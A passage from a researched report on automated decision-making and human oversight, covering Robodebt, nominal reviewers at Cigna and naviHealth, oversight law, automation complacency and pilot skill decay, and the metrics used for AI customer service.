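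An agency that judged such a program by the money it recovered would see little wrong with it, because a false debt that someone paid counted as much as a real one. The Australian government expected its package of benefit checks to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, and a rule that produced more false debts could appear to save more than an accurate one.

Accuracy checks would have exposed the problem, but *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* records that the department launched the full online scheme without properly evaluating its pilots. In Michigan, re-examining just ten of the program's own fraud findings, chosen at random, would have had a more than 99% chance of revealing at least five wrong ones. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider creating a body to audit automated decisions, and that agencies publish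 their rules for independent experts to examine.

Robodebt ran for more than two and a half years after its failures became public, so poor visibility does not explain why it lasted so long. By January 2017, four months after the full launch, newspapers were reporting many false debts, and one report described a young man's suicide. Tribunals also ruled against averaging in individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Ministers could have stopped the scheme then, but they defended it.

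### What a false debt cost the agency

The removal threshold, which is the cost of a check divided by the loss it prevents, depends on who bears that loss. Australians who repaid money under Robodebt paid an average of about A$1,970 each. Suppose each false debt costs its victim that much, and an officer's check costs A$100 and catches 80% of false debts. If the department had to bear the full loss, checking would save it money whenever more than about 6% of notices were wrong. If it bore only a twentieth of the loss, the threshold would be 127%, so the department would lose money by checking even if every notice were false.

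The department's position was even worse, because it kept the money. Catching a false debt would have taken an officer's time and reduced the amount the department recovered, so in purely financial terms no error rate could justify a check.

Courts later shifted part of the loss to the government. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved a further settlement and called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration". The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts this settlement at A$548.5 million and the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reports that most of that total was the false debts themselves, which the government cancelled or refunded. The two settlements added about A$660 million, including A$587 million in compensation, or about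 A$1,360 for each person affected. If officials had expected to pay that much per false debt, their threshold would have been about 9%, far below the error rate their own test suggested.

Michigan's agency also had little to lose at first, but it eventually refunded $20.8 million, or about $470 for each finding it reversed. At an error rate of 85%, a caseworker who caught 80% of the errors would have saved about $320 per case in refunds alone. That would have paid for more than six hours of work on each case at $50 an hour.

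Restoring human decisions also led to delays. An audit described by Michigan Capitol Confidential found about 800,000 open fraud investigations in December 2022, after the pandemic. The agency had not paid benefits in nearly 80% of them. Some of those claims were presumably fraudulent, but honest claimants in the backlog also had to wait for their money.

### Recent checks on benefits

The closest recent parallel is in Britain, where the tax authority, HMRC, stopped child benefit for 23,794 parents in an anti-fraud campaign. Polish Express' *Algorytm niesłusznie odbiera zasiłki*, citing The Guardian, reports that 17,048 of them (72%) were entitled to the benefit. Just over 1,100 were not, and more than 5,500 cases remained open. About 94% of the decisions in settled cases were wrong, almost the same share as in Michigan's first review. One parent lost the benefit after missing a flight because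 their child had a seizure at check-in.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has kept staff involved in its decisions. *Unreliable AI usage by DWP* (2025), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports that an AI tool the department used from 2020 to 2024 made correct matches in only 35% of cases, and staff had to correct the rest. The department has since begun testing machine learning to choose which Universal Credit claims to review, with staff still making every decision. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites research that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. That figure does not measure the new model, but selection for review should not count as proof, because at that rate about four in five debt notices would be wrong if every selection led straight to one.

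American states are adding automated checks on food stamp payments because they will face federal penalties for errors. The penalties apply from the 2028 fiscal year to states whose payment error rate exceeds 6%, according to Federal News Network's *Empowering public service* (2026). Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI to find mistakes before benefits go out. The penalties give states a reason to check payments, but they would do little for people wrongly refused food stamps unless wrongful refusals also counted as errors.

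FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs has lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, though the department says a trained employee decides every disability claim. The department has expanded a tool that gathers and summarizes evidence for those employees. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* reports that errors in collecting evidence rose from about 66,000 in the 2021 fiscal year to 329,000 in 2026. The department denies that the tool causes errors. Without the number of claims in each year, these counts can't show whether it does, but they do show that having a person make the final decision doesn't guarantee sound evidence.

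In New Zealand, a new law requires some people on benefits to confirm their circumstances at least once a year. Many did so on paper, the ministry fell behind on processing the forms, and some people lost their payments while they waited. The ministry has since repaid them. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits*, the ministry could not say how many people it had cut off or for how long, because that information was scattered across individual files.

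## Human reviewers who sign without reviewing

Australia's Robodebt scheme had no officer checking each debt. Other organizations require a person to sign every decision but give that person almost no chance to disagree. Such nominal review can do more harm than no review, because customers, courts and regulators rely on a check that nobody makes.

### How a check becomes a signature

Suppose a reviewer has seven hours a day to review 400 machine decisions. Agreeing with a decision takes 30 seconds, but disagreeing takes ten minutes because the reviewer has to write down reasons and attach evidence. Agreeing with all 400 would take 200 minutes, leaving time for about 23 disagreements. If the machine is wrong in 10% of cases, 17 of its 40 errors go through even if the reviewer recognizes every one. If the volume grows to 600 cases a day, the machine makes 60 errors and the reviewer has time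 for only 12 disagreements.

Targets make this worse because a manager can easily count how many cases a reviewer clears in an hour, but not how many errors the reviewer prevents, so a careful reviewer looks slow. The reviewer may also lack the information needed to disagree. Utah's doctors had to judge renewals based on what the chatbot had asked, and some reviewers see even less. These problems can affect even a fully alert reviewer, and long monitoring also wears down attention.

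People were signing off on work they hadn't reviewed long before AI. In many American states, a lender that wanted to take a home had to go to court, usually with a sworn statement from someone who had checked the loan records. After the housing crash, lenders had far more cases than their staff could check. Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, or roughly one a minute in a full-time job, without checking their contents. His testimony helped start the "robo-signing" scandal of 2010. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over this and other abuses. Many of the borrowers had missed payments, so a false affidavit did not always mean a wrongful foreclosure, but the courts relied on those signatures to distinguish these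 borrowers from people who had paid.

### Cigna's PxDx

American health insurers may refuse to pay for care that is not medically necessary, but in many states a doctor has to review the claim first. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, one of the largest insurers, met this requirement. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the test or treatment acceptable. If it is, Cigna can pay automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes to a company doctor to sign the denial.

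According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours altogether. Five minutes per claim would have required 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 75 doctors over the two months. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that period. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds, and former employees said the doctors never opened the patient's file. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled.

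Cigna had a financial reason to want a signature without a review. Former executives told ProPublica that a properly reviewed denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so the insurer had paid many small claims instead. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, so denials with a real review would probably have lost money. Cigna also estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If that held for the nerve test, Cigna could lose every appeal and still keep about 95% of the savings, minus the cost of handling some 890 appeals.

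Cigna disputes much of this. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a California lawsuit, it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and that PxDx speeds up payment of valid claims. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", and the company is quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* calling the process an industry standard. PxDx affects who pays for care that the patient has already received.

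A denial signed quickly may still be correct. If a plan excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor may need only the codes for the test and the diagnosis to see that. The codes were not enough in the case of Nicholas van Terheyden, whose doctor ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although only a test could have revealed one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

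The California court dismissed the plaintiffs' main claim for benefits but allowed their claims for breach of fiduciary duty and under the state's unfair competition law to proceed. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Under the timetable both sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request.

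### naviHealth and nH Predict

A second dispute concerns a much more expensive kind of care, nursing and rehabilitation after hospital stays. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages this care for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance for older and disabled Americans, funded largely by the government. naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict. The program estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with about six million earlier ones, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article critical of the industry.

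The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at the age of 91. UnitedHealth stopped covering his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The lawsuit alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors. The health news site STAT reported that managers had told clinical staff to keep stays within 1% of the program's estimate (InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*). On a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours, so staff could hardly add a day for anyone if the target applied to each patient, or could do so only by shortening another patient's stay if it applied to an average.

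UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions, and its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies nearly all the allegations. A Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and the program in 2019, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The increase is consistent with the allegation, but UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time as its software, so the program's own effect can't be determined from the increase.

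In the same March 2026 order, the court told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it developed nH Predict, how it rewarded staff for using it and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw it, but not the source code. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for asking to represent a class and planned for the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may slip, because in September the judge extended a deadline for expert evidence and asked both sides to propose new dates for the rest (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). The court has not yet ruled on whether nH Predict replaced the doctors' judgment.

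News reports often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The figure comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Reversals in so few, self-selected cases are very little evidence of the error rate in the rest. The 0.2% figure is also doubtful for these patients, because PBS reports the same appeal rate for 49 million denials by health insurers in 2021, while a federal inspection found far more appeals in nursing care.

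That inspection, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, provides better evidence. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests denied, all 19 insurers | 12% |
| Requests denied by naviHealth | 14% |
| Requests denied by insurers' own staff | 11% |
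| Requests denied by other contractors | 9% |
| Denials appealed | 18% |
| Appealed denials overturned | 95% |
| Appealed naviHealth denials overturned | 97% |

If every overturned denial was a mistake, at least 17% of all denials were wrong (95% of 18%). The true share could be as high as 99%, because nobody re-examined the 82% that patients did not appeal. Patients with strong cases may appeal more often, and an appeal may include new evidence. Still, UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its appealed denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. When nearly every appeal reverses the denial, the first review was either careless or badly informed. The inspection covered admissions and did not measure nH Predict's effect, so it can't settle Lokken's case, which is about ending a stay.

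Insurers reply that the figures are old. MedCity News (2026) quotes an industry group as saying that health plans have since dropped about 6.5 million requirements for advance approval. Volume may be part of the problem, since Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million advance approval decisions in 2024, according to KFF. But cost is a much weaker excuse for skipping a proper check here than it is for PxDx. KFF puts the average Medicare payment for a stay in a skilled nursing facility at $16,000, and an hour of a doctor's time would cost a tiny fraction of that.

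### Research on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by machine alone, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". He found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms, because a human overseer seems to make them safe. Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify using it at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could review that case.

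*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments with 370 measured effects. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Adding a person to a good AI therefore often did not help.

Results varied widely around the average. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination of the two outperformed either alone by about 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person made results worse by about 0.54. Combinations lost accuracy in decision tasks, such as classifying an image. They did better when the task was to create something, such as text, but only about a tenth of the effects came from these tasks, and the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

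Laws on human review deal almost entirely with decisions, the kind of task in which combinations of people and machines did worst. But the experiments also suggest that a reviewer is worth having when the person knows something the machine doesn't. A therapist who has watched a patient try to stand has that kind of knowledge, but a target of staying within 1% of a computer's estimate leaves little room to use it. The insurers' reversals on appeal also count against the strongest reading of Green's first point, because people at these companies could disagree with an earlier denial when they had a reason to check it and a file to check.

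### How laws define a real decision

If a law requires only that a human make the decision, companies can comply by hiring someone to sign. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, with exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent. So that a rubber stamp wouldn't exempt a decision from the article, European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture isn't enough.

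The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 closed another gap in the rules on automated decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a person whom a lender then refused credit. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even if the lender signs last. The court did not specify how often a lender must depart from the score before the decision counts as the lender's own.

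Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring or public benefits, to build them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. These requirements don't guarantee overseers enough time for each case. The EU has postponed the duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, National Law Review reports.

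Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act allows such decisions much more widely than before, except those based on sensitive data such as health records. People must be told about these decisions, and can contest them and ask for human intervention. Companies that provide these safeguards can usually automate lawfully, so they have less to gain from keeping a nominal reviewer.

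California, by contrast, tightened its rules for health insurance. Its law already allowed only a licensed physician or other qualified professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, a rule the plaintiffs accuse Cigna of breaking. A 2024 amendment, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity and requires the clinician to consider the patient's own history and circumstances. The law sets no minimum time for this review. A doctor who glances at the record and signs may formally comply, so evidence of what reviewers do is more important than their job title.

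### Measuring whether review is real

Several measurements can reveal nominal review, though each has an innocent explanation that an auditor would have to rule out.

| Measurement | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Far below the machine's error rate | The audit counts trivial errors that reviewers rightly ignore |
| Time per case | Too short to open the file | Two codes are enough to decide |
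| Planted errors caught | Reviewers miss most of them | The planted errors are harder than real ones |
| Reversals on appeal | Nearly all appeals succeed | Only people with strong cases appeal |

A low override rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are signing without reviewing, because an accurate machine seldom needs correcting. An organization has to compare the rate with an independent estimate of the machine's error rate. If an audit finds that 5% of the machine's decisions are wrong and reviewers override 0.5% of all decisions, they catch at most a tenth of the errors.

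Average time can mislead as well. A doctor who signs 99 claims instantly and studies one for two minutes also averages 1.2 seconds per claim. Reviewing only the doubtful claims might be sensible if the doctor had some way to recognize them. An auditor would need the time spent on each case and a record of whether the reviewer opened the file.

Planting errors is the most direct test of whether reviewers are checking, because the organization knows the right answers. If reviewers miss all 20 planted errors, their true catch rate is below about 15%, by the rule of three. The organization has to withdraw the planted cases before they affect anyone, and reviewers must not be able to tell them from real ones. None of the laws described above requires this test.

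### Should organizations remove these reviewers openly?

If a reviewer never changes anything, removing them saves money without making the decisions worse. It is also more honest, because patients would know that a computer had refused their claim and might be more willing to appeal. Regulators would examine the program instead of being reassured by a signature. For a $135 claim, a real review may never be worth its cost. The insurer could then either pay such claims without review, as Cigna once did, or let a computer deny them and say so, though California's rule forbids the second option. Alan Muney, the doctor who developed PxDx, argues that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care. That argument justifies an accurate list of exclusions, but it doesn't justify having a doctor sign each denial.

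The main objection is that a signature gives people grounds for legal action against the organization even when the signer reviewed nothing. Robo-signing was a scandal because employees had sworn to things they had not checked. The surviving claims against UnitedHealth likewise depend on its own documents, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. If the company had promised only a computer's decision, the plaintiffs might have had no contract claim left. A named doctor can also lose their licence, and patients have someone to complain to.

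However, a law can hold the company responsible for every automated decision and guarantee an appeal to someone with the time, the file and the authority to reverse it, so neither liability nor appeal has to depend on a person who pretends to check. Van Terheyden got his money by appealing to such a reviewer, after two Cigna doctors had signed off on denying his claim. But appeals protect only the people who make them, and in the federal inspection, more than four in five people who were refused a nursing place did not appeal. An organization that removes its nominal reviewers would therefore also have to re-examine a random sample of unappealed denials and pay for the errors it finds. Where no law imposes these duties, removing the signature could leave patients with less protection than they have now.

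## Loss of attention and skill in people who supervise automation

Cigna's doctors spent about a second on each claim, which was hardly enough time to check it. But people can supervise badly even when they have enough time and want to do it well. Their attention drifts when a machine rarely fails, and they lose skills they no longer use (skill decay).

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people who supervise automation in industrial plants and cockpits lose attention and skill. Engineers who consider operators unreliable try to automate as much of the job as they can. The operators are left with the tasks the engineers couldn't automate, and they also have to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

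Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. Alarms can detect abnormal readings instead, but then someone has to notice when an alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pipe leaks slowly and a controller keeps opening a valve wider to maintain the flow, the flow reading stays normal until the valve is fully open.

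Taking over from an automated system is difficult partly because manual skill can fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a novice, and may not know whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who responds to an alarm has no time for that. The job also needs more skill than usual at that point, because something has usually gone wrong.

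Bainbridge also worried that later supervisors of automated plants would lack the experience of the first, who had learned by running the plants manually. This was a prediction, and the paper reviews other people's research without reporting a new experiment.

### What people miss when they trust a machine

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well people notice automation failures. In two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while a program monitored the gauges. For some, the program's reliability stayed the same, and for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose program had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer failures than the others. When the gauges were their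 only task, people detected failures very well with either program, so they were able to see the failures but stopped looking for them when they had other work to do.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes more fully what appears to be one of these experiments, with 24 adults. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. The steady program corrected 14 of them for half of its users and nine for the other half, and users had to find the rest. The variable program alternated between these two levels. The researchers had told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel, but also that the program was not completely reliable.

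The group with the variable program soon detected more than 80% of the faults that the program missed, while the steady group's detection rate stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the steady group improved but did not catch up. The variable group steered and managed fuel just as well as the steady group, so its extra attention to the gauges did not measurably worsen its performance on those tasks.

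Within the steady group, people whose program missed two faults per block did no worse than people whose program missed seven, which somewhat surprised the researchers. In this range, higher reliability did not make people less attentive, though the groups were small. Even the better program failed every five minutes on average, far more often than most machines that organizations consider leaving unsupervised. The experiment therefore can't show how attention changes when reliability rises from 99% to 99.9%.

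People can also trust a machine too little. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants decided whether a signal was present, with help from a program that gave an answer and a confidence rating. The program would be right about 93% of the time with a neutral cut-off, but participants used its advice so inefficiently that they did little better than the worst of the comparison models. Pairs of people combined their judgments much more efficiently.

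*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes earlier research in which people helped by an aid better than themselves tended to do worse than the aid would alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern when they combined 106 experiments. People may also keep relying on an aid that is right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would do better to ignore it (Wickens and Dixon, 2007, among others).

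### The flying skills that pilots keep

Some skills fade faster than others. In a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, trainees learned to fly on instruments, stopped for four months and then took a test. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognizing abnormal situations. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked whether airline pilots who fly with automation show the same pattern. They tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full simulator. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

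Only two of the 16 pilots said they sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (which shows what control inputs to make) turned off. The group's handling skills were still mostly intact. With both systems off, the pilots strayed from the assigned course in one of 48 arrival tests and missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots in seven. With the autopilot on, the figures were zero and four.

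The 16 pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight computer. All had trained with beacons, but none still practised with them. Most could tune the equipment and reach the first beacon. After that, seven missed the point at which they should have abandoned the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

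The researchers also disabled the warnings that normally identify instrument faults and introduced three faults. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots took each step.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter wrong | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
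| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Nearly everyone noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what it was in time. In the airspeed test, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

About every two minutes during normal flight, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when they used the flight computer and 5% of the time when they navigated without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills if they mentally follow what the computer is doing. The correlations fit this explanation, but pilots who were already weaker at navigation may also have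 found it harder to follow the computer.

The study had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation. It shows what experienced pilots could no longer do well. The evidence that such skills fade comes mainly from experiments that tested people after a known break, like the one in 1971.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, the crew of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris faced much the same airspeed fault as the pilots in the simulator. All 228 people aboard died (*AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2012). The French accident investigation agency, BEA, published its final report in July 2012.

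The airspeed displays were wrong for about a minute at most, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. When the readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and two surprised co-pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude while the captain was resting. One of them pulled the nose up sharply. Within a minute, the aircraft had left the range of speeds and angles in which it could fly safely. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. They needed to lower the nose to recover, but they never understood that they were stalling. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, too late to save the aircraft.

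This matches much of Bainbridge's argument, because the automation handed over control when it could no longer handle the situation, to people who had no time to work out what was happening. But BEA's findings do not show that these pilots had lost a skill. Neither co-pilot had ever trained in flight, at high altitude, to handle the aircraft manually or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed. An internal Air France safety report, prepared after earlier incidents, comes closer to showing that skills had decayed. It found that long-haul pilots and those trained from scratch sometimes had poor piloting abilities, and described a notable loss of general aeronautical knowledge.

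The aircraft's design also made the pilots' task harder. It displayed no clear message that the airspeed readings disagreed. The stall warning depended on a sensor whose values the system rejected when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning could stop while the aircraft was still stalling. Airbus and Air France knew that the probes could fail and had begun to replace them. Air France had modified its first aircraft two days before the crash. Better probes would have made it less likely that the pilots had to take over from the autopilot, but would not have made them better prepared to do so.

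### From lost skill to removal

Loss of attention and skill might lead organizations to remove human reviewers altogether. At the bill-paying firm, the clerk's checks lost value because the program made fewer errors and the clerk caught a smaller share of them. The program's improvement would have reduced the value of the checks even if the clerk had stayed as attentive and skilled as before. The drop in the share of errors the clerk caught was only an assumption in that example.

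Evidence is mixed on whether people catch a smaller share of a machine's errors as it becomes more reliable. Research on people who watch for rare targets over long periods supports this, but the 1992 experiment found no such effect within the range of reliability it tested. The radiologists came to reject fewer of the clots that AI flagged, but a hospital would have to know what share of the AI's errors they caught to tell whether their checking had got worse.

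It is even less certain that organizations remove people for this reason. The closest example is the flight engineer, but the 1981 Task Force relied mainly on workload tests and had no evidence that engineers had become less attentive. An organization may also remove a person because the machine alone has become better than the person and machine together, even if the person has lost no skill.

Airlines and manufacturers responded to the crash of Air France 447 with more training. In September 2009 Airbus recommended simulator sessions for pilots to practice flying manually at high altitude and following the procedure for unreliable airspeed. In later guidance, the FAA proposed training pilots to handle stalls and the shock of an unexpected event. A lapse of attention, like that of the safety driver in Tempe, can also lead a company to add a second person or stop the operation.

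Bainbridge noted that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get so little practice on the job. If keeping one operator in practice costs $10,000 a year and the operator has to take over ten times a year, the training costs $1,000 per takeover. If the machine improves until a takeover is needed only once in ten years, the training costs $100,000 per takeover. An airline can justify that expense to save a full aircraft, but a firm that pays bills can't justify it to correct a $500 error. Loss of skill is therefore most likely to lead organizations to remove human review where each error costs little. This is an inference from the costs, and none of these studies tested it.

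If reviewers do lose attention and skill, the loss would be hard to detect, because an organization that never measures how many errors they catch may record the removal of human review as a saving made possible by a better machine.

It is clearer that skill decay makes it harder for an organization to bring people back. If the coders at the Bureau of Labor Statistics had gone years without coding before 2020, they would probably have been slower and less accurate when the work came back, and newer staff might never have learned it.

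### Practice, rotation and planted failures

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. A crude simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training also has to cover general problem-solving.

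The pilots' results suggest that the kind of practice matters. Seven of the 16 said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, but they did no better than the others on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. With so few pilots, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The results do indicate that practising steering by hand would be poorly targeted, since the pilots had mostly kept that skill.

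Rotation means that people and machines take turns at a task. In another experiment from 1992, Parasuraman and colleagues had 24 young adults do three simulated flying tasks by hand for ten minutes, then with one task automated for ten minutes, then by hand again. The participants repeated this sequence four times and showed no lasting loss of performance when they returned to manual control. The experiment shows that frequent switching does little harm, but not that rotation preserves skills over years, because ten minutes is too short for skills to decay. Selective automation provides some rotation without extra work, because people keep deciding the cases that the machine passes to them. However, they may still lose practice with ordinary cases, which they would have to handle if the machine stopped working.

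Planted errors can test whether reviewers are checking, and they might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. If a reviewer sees 10,000 decisions a week and ten are wrong, adding 90 planted errors raises the share of wrong decisions from one in 1,000 to about one in 100, for less than 1% more work. But more frequent errors may not improve the reviewer's catch rate. In the 1992 experiment, people who had seven failures to find in each block did no better than people who had two, while those whose program kept changing did much better. Varying the number of planted errors from week to week might therefore help more than just adding more of them, though the experiment did not test planted errors.

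Bainbridge warned against making the machine itself fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which people with a computer aid still made the decisions themselves, and the extra work of checking the aid made overall performance worse.

The other approach is to make supervision less dependent on attention and skill. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, and that they shut a process down automatically where this is simple and cheap, such as by stopping a metro train. For processes that can't simply stop and can fail within seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would be adequate. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the system.

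## AI in customer service

When a company uses AI to answer customers, usually nobody at the company reads the answers before they go out, so only the customer checks them. A drive-through customer notices a wrong burger within minutes. But people ask about an airline's refund rules because they don't know them, so they can't tell when an answer is wrong.

AI customer service agents use a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write fluent replies. The company gives the agent access to help pages and customer records, and may let it take actions such as issuing a refund. The agent passes the case to a human employee if the customer asks for a person or if it reaches a limit the company has set.

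### What a resolution rate counts

Companies can judge an AI service agent by its resolution rate (the share of cases it closes without a person), its accuracy, how often customers come back with the same problem, and how satisfied customers say they are. The resolution rate is the easiest to collect because software can count the chats that end without a transfer. Measuring accuracy requires someone who knows the right answers to read a sample of chats.

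Suppose a company counts as resolved every chat that ends without a transfer to a person, and then makes the button for reaching a person harder to find. The table shows what might happen to 1,000 customers before and after the change.

| Outcome | Button easy to find | Button hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer from the AI | 550 | 550 |
| Wrong answer that the customer believes | 60 | 60 |
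| Customer gives up | 90 | 190 |
| Transfer to a person | 300 | 200 |
| Reported resolution rate | 70% | 80% |

The reported rate rises by ten points, but the AI helps no more customers than before and 100 more give up. Repeat contacts would reveal some of them if the company could link a customer's phone call to an earlier chat. Customers who leave for a competitor or believe a wrong answer don't contact the company again, so they make the repeat-contact rate look better too.

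Satisfaction scores can mislead when AI and people handle different questions. Suppose human agents satisfy 90% of customers with easy questions and 70% of those with hard ones. If AI takes over the easy questions and satisfies 75% of those customers, it scores higher than the human agents, who now handle only hard questions, even though they did better on the easy ones.

### McDonald's drive-through orders

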